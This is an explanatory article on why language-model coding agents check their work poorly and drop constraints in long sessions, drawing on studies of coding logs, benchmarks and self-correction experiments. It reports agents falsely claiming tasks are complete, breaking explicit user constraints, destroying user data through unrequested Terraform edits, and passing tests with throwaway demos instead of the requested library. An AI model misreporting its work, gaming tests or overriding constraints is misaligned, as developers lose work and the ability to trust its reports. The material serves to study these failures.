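# Why language models check their own work poorly and lose track of constraints in long contexts

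## What it means for a model to check its work and keep to a constraint

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting each piece from the text before it. Programmers now give these models jobs that last for hours, and they often complain that the models report work as correct when it is not and stop following conditions set at the start.

Robert C. Martin, who signed the Agile Manifesto and wrote *Clean Code* (2008), made the complaint about conditions in April 2026. *Clean Code for AI Agents* (2026) ranks his book among the most influential software books of the last couple of decades. In a post on X, reproduced in the weblog entry *AIs aren't good rule followers* (2026), he wrote, "The older the rule in the context window, the less priority it is given." The context window is roughly the text a model can use at a given moment. Martin wrote that the best way to enforce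 rules is with external tools that alert the model when it has failed. He named acceptance tests, which run the finished program against examples of what it should do; linters, which read source code without running it and report every place that matches a forbidden pattern; dependency checkers, which report when one part of a program relies on a part it should not; the CRAP score, which flags code that is complicated and thinly tested; and mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program and counts how many the tests catch.

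Each of these three claims could be true without the others: models check their own work poorly, models follow constraints less reliably as the context grows, and external tools avoid both problems.

Martin's post does not mention self-checking, but the linter he recommends to catch broken rules would be unnecessary if models reliably checked their own work against those rules.

Reehals (2026), in *The $1 House Still Needs a Site Survey*, recounts a livestream interview in which Martin preferred tools to prompts because whatever is at the top of a long context loses influence as the window fills. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, lists forgetting constraints in mid-conversation among the common faults of coding assistants. The post attributes the problem to the age of a rule, while the interview attributes it to how full the window is. These are different causes, since a rule restated a minute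 ago in a very long session is recent but has a lot of text around it. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) gives a wider set of causes for the company's own coding agent. It says the model follows a written prohibition most of the time, but can fail under pressure, in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it opens contains planted instructions.

There is also evidence that newer models follow rules better than older ones. In *From prompt rules to failing tests*, current models followed an explicit rule surprisingly well, even though the experiment began as an attempt to prove that agents forget written rules. The same instruction file failed almost every time with the previous generation. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic describes its own model as much less likely than recent ones to act outside its boundaries. A claim that AIs follow rules badly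 therefore needs a date and a model's name.

Martin uses the external tools he recommends. In Clean Coders' *Agentic Discipline 6*, a demonstration from his training site, one agent writes code until the acceptance tests pass, another reworks it until it meets two quality thresholds, and a later agent runs mutation tests on the result. Microsoft (2026) also recommends external tools, but advises keeping a written rule where no tool can enforce it or where the model needs it before choosing how to build something. In the second case, even a reliable check may catch the problem only after the work is done, too late to save it.

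### The text a model works from

Models process text as tokens, chunks that are often a short word or part of a longer one. AI Toolbox's *Claude context window token limits 2026* gives a rule of thumb of about 1,800 tokens per 1,000 words for Anthropic's current models. The context window is the text a model can take into account when it produces its next token. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has a context window of up to a million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*.

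Anthropic counts the standing instructions, every message, every document and tool result, the tool descriptions, and the model's reply as part of the context window. The model keeps no separate record of the conversation between requests, so software sends the history again each time. A rule given at the start can affect a later reply only if its text is still in what the software sends. A large window does not fully solve this problem, because accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, which calls this effect context rot.

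Attention is the step inside the model that lets earlier text affect the next token. The model holds each token as a list of numbers. At a given position, it scores every token so far for its relevance to that position, then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weight of token *i* is exp(*s*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all the tokens *j*, where *s* is a token's score. The model then blends information from the tokens in those proportions. It repeats this operation many times, in parallel and in successive layers, with different scores each time. A token can therefore be in the context window but have little influence on the output because its weights are close to zero, and much of the argument about long contexts is about this possibility.

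Position in the conversation also matters because of the difference between the system prompt, which the maker of an application places ahead of the conversation, and user messages, which the person using the application supplies. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, instructions in the system prompt carry more weight than those in project files. Many teams keep their rules in a project file named CLAUDE.md, which is not part of the system prompt, though they might reasonably assume it is. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that the file's contents arrive as a user message after the system prompt, as "context, not enforced configuration", with no guarantee of strict compliance.

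An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it stops. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which supplies its context, runs its tools and controls what it may do. Usage of the term has not settled. In SE Radio's *Birgitta Boeckeler on Harness Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), Boeckeler treats the coding agent itself as a harness and separates it from an "expanded harness" that users build around it. To open a file, for example, the model writes a request, the harness opens the file and adds its contents to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. A rule in the context can only make some outputs more likely than others, whereas a rule in the harness can block a request after the model has written it.

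Many current models are reasoning models, which write out working before they answer. This working takes up tokens. In Anthropic's interface, it stays in the context through a run of tool calls and drops out once the user sends another message. If the model concludes in its working that a certain table holds customer records, that conclusion is missing from the next turn unless the model also wrote it in its reply or a file.

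### An invoicing program

Suppose a small company gives a coding agent the task of adding discounts to its invoicing program. The owner also types three constraints, which are rules the agent must follow throughout the task: never edit the migrations folder, store money as whole cents, and ask before deleting data.

Migrations are scripts that change the structure of a database, and each one runs once, in order. If someone rewrites an old one, databases that have already run it no longer match those built from the new version. Anthropic's guidance uses "migrations are append-only" as a sample rule. The instruction about the folder is a prohibition.

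Storing money as whole cents is a requirement. Computers usually hold decimal fractions as binary approximations, so 0.1 plus 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Storing $1.96 as 196 keeps such errors off invoices. This constraint applies to nearly every line of code the agent writes to handle prices, while the constraint on deletion may not apply for hours and then apply to a single action.

All three together come to fourteen words, or about 25 tokens. Once the session reaches 500,000 tokens, they make up one in every 20,000.

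### Checking work

Verification means deciding whether work meets a stated condition, and a verifier is any person, model or program that accepts or rejects work on that basis. A verifier can err by accepting wrong work (a miss) or by rejecting right work (a false alarm). A sound verifier never accepts work that breaks the condition it checks. For example, a program that receives the complete list of changed files and rejects any list containing a migrations file is sound for the condition that no migrations file is changed, but it does not check whether the discounts are right. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound.

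People say that a model "doesn't check its work" to describe three different faults. The simplest is that the model never did a check. For example, the agent finishes the discount code and writes that all tests pass, but it never ran them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this pattern inaccurate self-reporting in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a study of more than 20,000 real coding sessions. They use the term for cases where the agent claims that work is complete when it is partial or unverified.

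An agent may also check its work badly. Suppose an invoice has three items at $1.96 each and a 15 percent discount. If the program discounts each line and rounds, it takes off 29 cents three times, or 87 cents. If it discounts the total of $5.88, it takes off 88 cents. Code that uses one method for the lines and the other for the total produces an invoice that doesn't add up, even though every amount is in whole cents. If the agent rereads this code and approves it, that is a miss. It could also raise a false alarm about correct rounding and change code that was fine. This kind of rereading is self-review, in which a model re-examines its own answer with no new information from outside. Running the program on the invoice would not be self-review, because the result is new information that the model did not write.

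The last kind of failure is finding an error without fixing it. For example, the agent reports the missing cent and corrects the printed invoice but leaves the stored total wrong. Detecting errors and repairing them are separate abilities, but an experiment that compares only the final answers before and after a review cannot distinguish them, because a model that finds every error and repairs none gets the same score as one that finds nothing.

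Martin's later practice shows how hard it is to interpret an audit. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) quotes his August 2026 posts about a loop in which agents diagnose faults, fix them, audit the fixes and repair what the audit turned up. The auditing agent "often finds things to fix", which is evidence against the claim that models cannot check work at all. The same model "almost always passes the second audit". The repairs may have been good or the second audit may have been lenient, and a pass looks the same in both cases. Martin advises reading an agent's audit of its own work very carefully, especially the part about gaps and things not done. Goldsmith distinguishes checks by their consequences, since a model's audit is advice whereas a failed mutation score can stop the run.

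### Losing a constraint

Constraints also fail in different ways, and the same broken rule can have any of four histories.

The rule may no longer be in the model's context. When a session exceeds the context window, the harness can replace older parts with a summary, a step called compaction, and the summary may omit the rule. If the owner of the invoicing program stated the prohibition on migrations only in conversation, the agent that edits a migration in the fourth hour may be working from a context that no longer includes the prohibition.

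The text of a requirement can also be present but have little influence. The agent creates a discount field with decimals even though the requirement to use whole cents is clearly worded, nothing contradicts it, and the agent could quote it on request. This is the failure Martin's post describes.

Sometimes a constraint influences the model, but something else influences it more. This may be a habit from training, such as storing prices as decimals, which a great deal of published code does. Tang and colleagues found agents adding checks for unusual cases to scripts that the developer had explicitly asked them to keep minimal, a pattern they call default-driven override. Another instruction may also outweigh the constraint. If an agent has been told to ask before deleting and the owner then says "clear out the old test customers", the agent may take the more recent instruction as permission.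 Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two project rules that contradict each other.

The last possibility is that the agent misunderstood the constraint. Discounts probably need a new column in the database, and a new column normally needs a new migration. An agent could reasonably think that adding a migration file doesn't count as editing the folder, but the owner may have meant that nobody should touch the folder at all. It is also unclear whether "deleting data" covers overwriting a record or resetting a test database. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked for pagination and got endless scrolling instead of numbered pages.

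How a rule came to be broken matters because the remedies differ. Putting the rule back into the context helps if it was deleted, but repeating it doesn't help if it was ambiguous. Yet a developer may see the same result in both cases, such as a changed file in a folder that should have been left alone. The categories used by Tang and colleagues show how hard it is to separate the causes. Their "context loss" covers any failure to carry earlier decisions forward, whether or not the text was still in the window, and their "instruction-following failure" covers whatever is left after more specific causes have been ruled out. When two researchers labelled the same 100 episodes by hand, they chose the same cause in 65. The model that did the labelling could not determine a cause from the log for about 27 percent of all episodes. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can control exactly what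 text the model receives, so they know from the start whether a rule was deleted. They can rarely tell this from records of ordinary work, though those records are much better evidence of how often models break rules.

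## Broken constraints and false reports of success in real coding work

Tang and colleagues drew their 20,574 sessions from logs that developers had made public, covering 1,639 software repositories from September 2024 to April 2026. Most came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories alongside the code, and the other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection of such logs. About 60 percent of the sessions took place in a code editor, where the developer can watch each change. The rest used a command-line agent, which developers tend to use for larger jobs.

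### Counting complaints

The researchers could not know what every developer wanted, so they counted an episode only when the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read each session as a whole and wrote a short record of every such episode, with quotations. The same model then discarded the records that the quotations did not support, which cut the number of episodes from 29,896 to 16,118. The most common fault in the discarded records was a claim that an agent had not done something, when it might have done it without the log recording it.

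Two people checked 200 of the surviving records and judged 93 percent of them genuine. Annotators also reread 30 sessions to look for missed episodes and gave the model an average of 1.77 out of 2 for coverage. The model labeled episodes less reliably than it found them. In a sample of 100, its label for what went wrong matched the experts' 84 percent of the time, and its label for the cause matched 72 percent.

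The most common fault was violating an explicit constraint, which agents did in 38.33 percent of the episodes. They misreported their own work in 22.58 percent. In one session, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a task was completely finished, and the agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it. In 27.56 percent of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken a constraint, for example by claiming to have met a condition it had not met.

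These percentages are shares of complaints. They do not mean that agents break 38 percent of the rules they receive, because nobody counted the rules that agents kept. The method also leaves out mistakes that agents fixed before the developer noticed. Still, among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, agents corrected themselves unprompted in only about 45.

In 90.50 percent of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Eleven episodes left damage that was hard to undo. In one of these, an agent helping with passwordless login edited Terraform files, which define the cloud infrastructure that Terraform builds. According to the developer, the change destroyed existing user data, and the agent's next change would have destroyed it again.

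Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints per developer message fell, but constraint violations and misreporting both grew as a share of complaints because complaints about other faults fell faster. For example, if complaints per 100 messages fell from ten to six, and those about constraints fell from four to three, the share about constraints would rise from 40 to 50 percent. Faulty code and wrong diagnoses were among the faults whose share fell. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards what a program can easily score, such as passing tests, and that keeping to a developer's constraints and reporting honestly are harder to score. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

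Command-line sessions also became more common over the period, and users complain less per message in them, which may explain some of the overall fall. The share of constraint violations grew in both editor and command-line sessions. The growth in misreporting is not statistically significant in either group alone, so it is weaker evidence of a change in the agents.

### What the logs show about causes

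The labelling model attributed only 4.30 percent of episodes to lost context and 36.49 percent to a failure to follow a clearly received instruction. Among constraint violations, it attributed 73.68 percent to that failure. At face value, these figures suggest that losing track of rules is not the main reason agents break them.

However, instruction-following failure is the category for episodes that fit no other, so the label doesn't show why the failure happened. If a rule was still in the context window but had little influence because 300,000 tokens of other text surrounded it, the episode would probably fall into this category.

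The low figure of 4.30 percent makes it unlikely that most complaints were about agents contradicting something settled earlier in the conversation. But it doesn't measure how often a rule lost influence while its text was still in the context. Logs rarely show whether a broken rule was still there, because they don't necessarily include the exact text that the harness sent to the model. Many sessions were also short, with a median of three developer messages in editors and five on the command line, although an agent can fill a lot of context between two messages.

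### When an agent says it is finished

Developers don't complain about false reports they believe. A benchmark can catch these reports with tests that the agent never sees. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine frontier models 69 long programming tasks totalling 574 steps. A typical step is to update an interpreter for the Lua programming language from version 5.3 to 5.4. The agent has two to four hours for each step and starts from the code it left after the previous one. A hidden verifier then grades the result, often by running the relevant standard's official test suite or by comparing the result with an established program.

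Agents failed 65 percent of the steps. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 2,157 final reports from the agents without telling it which model had written them or whether the step had passed. In 52 percent of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no failing check or missing feature. In another 26 percent, it named a specific problem and stopped anyway. In only 3 percent of the reports on failed steps did the agent give the time limit as a reason for stopping, and 19 percent of failed steps ended with no final report.

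Agents also gave a clean report of completion in 73 percent of the steps that passed. Out of 100 steps, then, about 65 fail and agents report 34 of these as complete, while 35 pass and agents report 26 of these as complete. Of these 60 clean reports, 34, or 57 percent, are wrong. A developer who knew only the overall failure rate should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that a step failed by just eight points after a clean report, from 65 to 57 percent.

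Models differed widely in how reliable their reports were. Clean reports from Opus 5.5 were wrong 26 percent of the time, against an overall failure rate of 43 percent. The figures were 38 and 51 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, and 82 and 86 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7, whose clean reports therefore gave almost no information about whether the work had succeeded. The two Claude models named gaps in 68 and 52 percent of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37 percent. Opus 5.5 classified some of its own reports, and models can be lenient toward their own work, but it only had to identify what a report claimed, not judge whether the claim was true. When the researchers had 209 of the steps labelled again, the labels agreed 94.5 percent of the time.

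This benchmark counts a step as wrong if it fails even one check. Most verifiers also retest earlier behaviour, so an old defect can make a step fail even when the new work is sound. Steps that require faster code, about a fifth of the total, also fail unless the speedup beats that of a reference solution. In 88.2 percent of the failures on those steps, the code was correct but not fast enough, so an agent that called such a step complete was overconfident but had not delivered broken code.

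Lack of time explains few of the failures, since only 12 percent of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used 24 to 37 percent of the time allowed, leaving 77 to 93 minutes unused. Runs in which a model failed a step lasted about as long as runs in which it passed the same step. Zeng and colleagues conclude that agents stop when they judge the work complete. They add that these runs cannot show whether more time would help, because failing agents seldom use all the time they have.

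Agents also falsely report completion in work other than building software. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps where researchers can check an agent's claim against a database. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, false claims of success accounted for 75.8 percent of failures. False claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents said they were finished after very little exploration.

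### Tests that share the agent's mistake

Agents in *Multi-step SWE* typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. An agent's own tests can contain the same mistake as its code. Suppose the owner of the invoicing program wants the 15 percent discount taken off the total, so that three items at $1.96 each get 88 cents off. The agent instead applies the discount to each line and rounds each result, so its code takes off 87 cents, and it writes a test that expects 87 cents. The test passes, but it would fail if somebody later corrected the code.

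In circular testing, the same misreading of the specification produces both the code and the test, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right. In one *Multi-step SWE* run, Qwen 3.8 Max was building a mail server. To match a test it had written, it reversed the order of the arguments in a command that moves messages between folders. The command's official specification was in its workspace and gave the opposite order.

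Tests that the agent didn't write can also cover too few cases to expose a misreading. One task asks for a CSS layout engine, which works out where each element goes on a web page. Fable 5.1 built one that passed every public test but gave the wrong size to floats, which are elements that sit to one side while text flows around them. The public tests include two cases of float layout and the hidden tests include 22. Writing more tests itself might not have helped the agent, because it would probably have based the expected sizes on the same wrong idea of how floats work.

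According to Zeng and colleagues, runs that passed the same steps differed mainly in what they checked against. On a task to implement TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Opus 5.5 built BoGo, a conformance test suite from the makers of another TLS library, and fixed the bugs it exposed. A failing run by Gemini 4 Argon tested only against OpenSSL, a widely used TLS program. This check was not circular, because OpenSSL is also independent of the agent. But connecting to a program that follows the protocol correctly tests only part of the protocol, while a conformance suite also covers unusual and malformed messages.

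Comparing the result with the original program can serve the same purpose. While modernising an old web application, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library called Guice without being asked, and the upgrade changed how the application handled two kinds of request. In another run, the model made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, found the difference and undid the upgrade.

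Zeng and colleagues give examples of this pattern but do not count them. *FeatureArc* (2026) has figures for a similar setting, in which agents add to a program in stages and hidden tests grade each stage. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7 percent passed the hidden tests. For the same task and stage, runs that ended with their own tests passing did well on the hidden tests 52.9 percent of the time, compared with 47.9 percent for runs that ended with their own tests failing. An agent's own tests were therefore nearly useless for predicting the hidden result. In 239 stages, the agent began from sound code, tested every stated criterion and passed its own tests, but failed the hidden ones. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4 percent of these failures, and missed cases or partial work for 24.3 percent.

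*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) comes closer to measuring circularity directly. Each model wrote test suites from a specification alone. The researchers then ran the suites on a correct human-written program and on incorrect programs written for the same request.

| Model | Suites that passed the correct human program | Suites that failed a wrong program | Repositories with a wrong program |
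|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

A good suite would score near 100 percent in both of the middle columns. Fable 5's suites rejected correct human work more often than wrong work, which would be expected from circular testing if the tests fit the model's own reading of the request. But the samples are small, and the 13.0 percent figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 29 percent. GLM-5.2's suites rejected most of the wrong programs, but also more than half of the correct ones.

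Misreading is only part of the explanation. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), 88 percent of the tests that agents wrote were valid, meaning that a correct reference program passed them. Yet the best agent's suites caught only 55 percent of the small faults that researchers had planted in the program, and four of the six agents caught fewer than 40 percent. The suites were often too small and left out the combinations of inputs that would have exposed a fault. The 88 percent figure can be consistent with the low pass rates in *BOBA* because a suite passes only if every test in it passes. If each test had an independent 88 percent chance of being valid, a suite of ten would be entirely valid only about 28 percent of the time.

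Giving the agent the grading tests works around its misreading, but the agent may then pass the tests without building what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could run the tests passed them with a throwaway demonstration, while the library the user had requested was unused or missing.

### Evidence that agents explained away

In many of the failures that Zeng and colleagues examined, the agent had already seen evidence of the defect. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was working on PDAL, a program for processing three-dimensional scans, and got NaN ("not a number") where the documentation specified 0. It accepted this because the previous release's code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Fable 5.1, while moving a project from Python 2 to Python 3.14, ran a type checker, which looks for places where code uses the wrong kind of value. It flagged 11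 methods, which the agent judged acceptable.

These agents ran a check that worked, then made the wrong decision about what to do with the result. An agent needs some freedom to dismiss warnings, since its own tests are often wrong and type checkers raise false alarms. But the agent deciding whether a warning counts is also trying to finish the task. *FeatureArc* found that agents usually dismissed their own failing tests. They also tested about as much after a failed stage as after a successful one. Opus 5.5 used 15.0 percent of its tool calls for testing after a failure and 15.3 percent after a success.

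### Reports that the agent's own records contradict

A hidden verifier shows that a report was wrong, but not whether the agent had grounds for it at the time. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared reports with the agents' own records. They sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each where possible, which gave them 435 reports of actual work. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports, or 37.24 percent. Because this count doesn't depend on developers complaining, it is a better guide than Tang and colleagues' figures to how often developers encounter such claims.

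A separate analysis covered 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69.3 percent of these, the agent had overstated its success. In the rest, it had misdescribed what a check found, credited work to the wrong file or version, or given a faulty technical explanation.

In most of the worked examples, the agent did real work but claimed more than that work established. One developer reported that database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables and wrote that this ensured they existed. The routine discarded every instruction it received, because each one began with a comment, and the same errors came back. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to a different branch from the one awaiting review. A third ran a linter, kept only the line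 of output with the number of files checked (236), and reported "All clean". That line showed only that the linter had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

Sorting out a false claim took an average of 4.29 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The median time was 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases pull the average up.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) applied a narrower standard. They had coding agents build new agents, extend existing ones, or raise an existing agent's benchmark score. They counted a final report as unsupported only if the agent's own actions, files or feedback contradicted it; failing the hidden tests was not enough. By this standard, 6 of the 42 reports on building new agents and 3 of the 19 on raising scores were unsupported. All nine were among the 40 reports that claimed completion, while the other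 21 reports admitted partial or complete failure.

In four of the six cases on building new agents, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its code-repair program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 called a web research agent complete and validated, and said that all its citations resolved. One round earlier, a judge had scored both practice cases at 5 out of 100 and reported no matching citations.

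The agents that coding agents built or extended could also make false claims. Wang and colleagues examined 33 deliveries in which a coding agent had added features to an existing agent. In 13 of them, the extended agent reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted. One reported that it had applied a change exactly once when it had not applied it at all.

The share of false reports is 15 percent in *AgentSWE*, 37 percent in SWE-chat and, among clean reports only, 57 percent in *Multi-step SWE*. The models, the tasks and the standard for counting a report as false all differ. If an agent's only test is circular, its report can match its records perfectly and still be wrong about the program. Such a report fails the hidden verifier but may pass an audit of the records.

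### Agents that said they would stop and kept editing

An agent can also make a correct statement about its work and still not act on it. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) studied refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing its behaviour. A simulated developer asked agents to refactor each of 60 small, already clean Java programs ten times in a row, without saying what to change. Five models worked through all 60 programs, for a total of 3,000 turns. Standard measures of code quality improved mostly in the first turn and then levelled off, but the agents left the code alone in only 454 turns.

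On the 50 shorter programs, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped editing earliest, at turn 3.24 on average. When the developer asked again, it resumed and changed 6.69 times as many lines as the original program contained. After first stopping, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.44 times as many lines as the original contained, and GPT-5.5 changed 0.40 times as many. GPT-5.4 never stopped, so its figure was zero.

Jiang and colleagues also report that agents edited the code in the same turn in which they said it needed no more changes. On the shorter programs, Sonnet 4.6 did this in 36.0 percent of the turns with such a statement, Opus 4.8 in 24.3 percent and the GPT models in 4 to 16 percent. On ten larger student projects, Opus 4.8 did it in 71.7 percent of such turns.

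These rates deserve less weight than the line counts. The researchers found the statements with a keyword search, which they tuned on the turns with no edits. They report its precision as 0.72, so 28 percent of the turns it flagged did contain edits, and they count those same turns as contradictions. In some of them, the agent may have declared the code finished and edited it anyway, while in others it may have used a similar phrase about one part of the code and then changed another. The published figures do not separate the two cases.

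The simulated developer is also a deliberately bad case. It kept asking, so an agent that resumed editing was following its latest instruction, not breaking a rule. The researchers did not check whether the programs still worked afterwards, and the models are a generation behind Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Within those limits, the line counts show that agents that had judged the code finished resumed editing when asked again, even though the request contained no new information about the code.

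## Why asking a model to review its own answer often adds nothing

The easiest response to a doubtful report of success is to ask the model to check its work again. This is no longer self-review if the model also searches the documentation or reads a comment from the owner, because any improvement may then come from the new information. Even a bare request to try again can add information. If the owner makes it only when an invoice is wrong, the model can infer that there is an error.

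### Early gains that depended on the answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-review, which they called intrinsic self-correction. The model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, then answers again using the review. Earlier studies had reported large gains from similar procedures, but in two of them the researchers used the correct answer to decide when to stop. The model therefore never reviewed an answer that was already right, so it could not replace a right answer with a wrong one.

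With that stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Without it, accuracy fell to 38.1 percent after one review. The gain is weak evidence that the model could review its own answers. Each question has five options and the model had up to two reviews, so replacing each rejected answer with a random untried option would have raised accuracy to 87.9 percent.

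GPT-4 initially scored 95.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Its score rose to 97.5 percent with the stopping rule, but without it fell to 91.5 percent after one review and 89.0 percent after two. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses these totals to show that GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 answers from right to wrong in the first review. The number of right answers out of 200 fell from 191 to 183, and the review could have corrected at most the nine that were wrong to begin with.

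Huang and colleagues found simpler explanations for two other reported successes. One was multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, a debate that used nine responses scored 83.0 percent, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2 percent. The other was a task to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt had not made clear that every word was required. When the researchers stated this requirement there, a single attempt covered 81.8 percent of the words, and a review lowered this to 75.1 percent.

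The models in these experiments are three years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The flaws in method still matter because some of them recur in newer work.

### People and models reviewing under the same conditions

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. Each person or model first answered a question. They then saw the question again with an earlier answer and decided, with no other information, whether to keep or change that answer.

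The first of three tasks was to guess the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with each of 908 film reviews. The second, MalAlgoQA, was to pick which of four lines of reasoning leads to a given answer, possibly a wrong one, to a maths question. The third, TISER, was to answer questions about the order and timing of events. Four of the five main models date from 2024, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025. The human participants were crowdworkers in India with at least a high-school education, about five for each question.

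| Reviewer | Film ratings, mean squared error (lower is better) | MalAlgoQA, percent right | TISER, percent right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
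| People, average | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |

People improved on all three tasks. They had more room to improve on film ratings, where they started worse than every model. On MalAlgoQA, though, people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both started at about 83 percent, and people gained five points while Claude lost more than one. People also changed their answers less often, and a larger share of their changes were improvements.

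A second attempt can differ from the first by luck, so Tao and colleagues ran each model ten times and compared reviewing an answer with answering again without seeing it. On film ratings, review was significantly worse for all five models. On MalAlgoQA, the only significant difference was that Claude scored two points lower with review. Review produced one significant gain, on TISER, where Claude scored 54.8 percent with review and 53.0 percent when answering afresh, although the researchers write that there were no such gains. The difference is only four or five questions out of 250, but it is large relative to the variation between runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

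The prompt partly caused the poor film ratings. It described the earlier rating as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own, and asked the model to agree or disagree. When the researchers instead told models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes, and the loss shrank but did not disappear.

An appendix tests two newer models on MalAlgoQA. After the models reviewed their own answers, GPT-5-mini went from 96.78 to 96.36 percent and GPT-5.2 from 84.21 to 83.14 percent, averaged over five runs. The first drop is smaller than the usual variation between runs. GPT-5.2 started about 13 points below the smaller GPT-5-mini, which is odd and makes it risky to conclude much from its figures. The appendix is some evidence that the lack of improvement persisted beyond 2024, but it covers only one task and no current-generation models.

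### Can a review help without new information?

Tao and colleagues explain their results with an argument from information theory. Let *X* be the question, *A* the model's first answer and *Y* the correct answer. The model produced *A* using only *X*, its fixed parameters and random sampling, so *A* adds no information about *Y* for anyone who already has the question and the model. In symbols, *H*(*Y* | *X*, *A*) = *H*(*Y* | *X*), where *H* is entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains. The second pass uses only *X*, *A* and the same parameters, so the review cannot reduce the uncertainty about *Y*.

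The argument is valid, but its conclusion applies to a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains given the available information, however hard it is to work out the answer from that information. Suppose the question is which two primes multiply to 8,051. The number determines the answer, 83 and 97, so the entropy is zero before anyone does any work. A model can still answer 87 and 93. If it then multiplies these together, it gets 8,091 and learns that it was wrong. It learns this without any outside information, by doing a calculation it had not done before.

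A review can therefore help when checking an answer is easier than finding it and the model actually checks it. The lack of new outside information doesn't rule this out, because working through a problem before answering adds none either and can still help.

The argument is stronger for film ratings, because a review's text does not fully determine the rating its author chose, and rereading it adds no information. But even there, the argument implies only that a second pass cannot beat the best possible use of the text. It does not imply that accuracy will fall, since a model could keep every rating. The losses must have another cause, perhaps wording in the prompt that encourages disagreement or a drift toward the ratings the model gives by default.

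The human results are the clearest evidence that a lack of new information cannot fully explain why the models failed to improve. People received no new information either, but they did improve. They may have checked more carefully on the second pass or got better with practice, but the experiment does not distinguish these possibilities.

The researchers also express their results in bits of information gained, but they acknowledge that this measure restates accuracy in different units. It therefore isn't separate support for the argument. On the multiple-choice task, the measure is the change in the logarithm of the model's chance of giving the right answer, so a fall from 50 to 25 percent is a loss of one bit.

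### What a second look does to accuracy

The effect of a review depends on how many errors the model catches, how many right answers it wrongly flags, and how well it redoes the flagged ones. Suppose a model gets a share *p* of its answers right on the first pass. On review, it flags a share *d* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones (the false-alarm rate). It then redoes every flagged answer and gets a share *r* of them right.

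Wrong answers make up 1 − *p* of the total, so the review turns *r*(1 − *p*)*d* of all answers from wrong to right. It also turns (1 − *r*)*pf* from right to wrong. The result is:

change in accuracy = *r*(1 − *p*)*d* − (1 − *r*)*pf*

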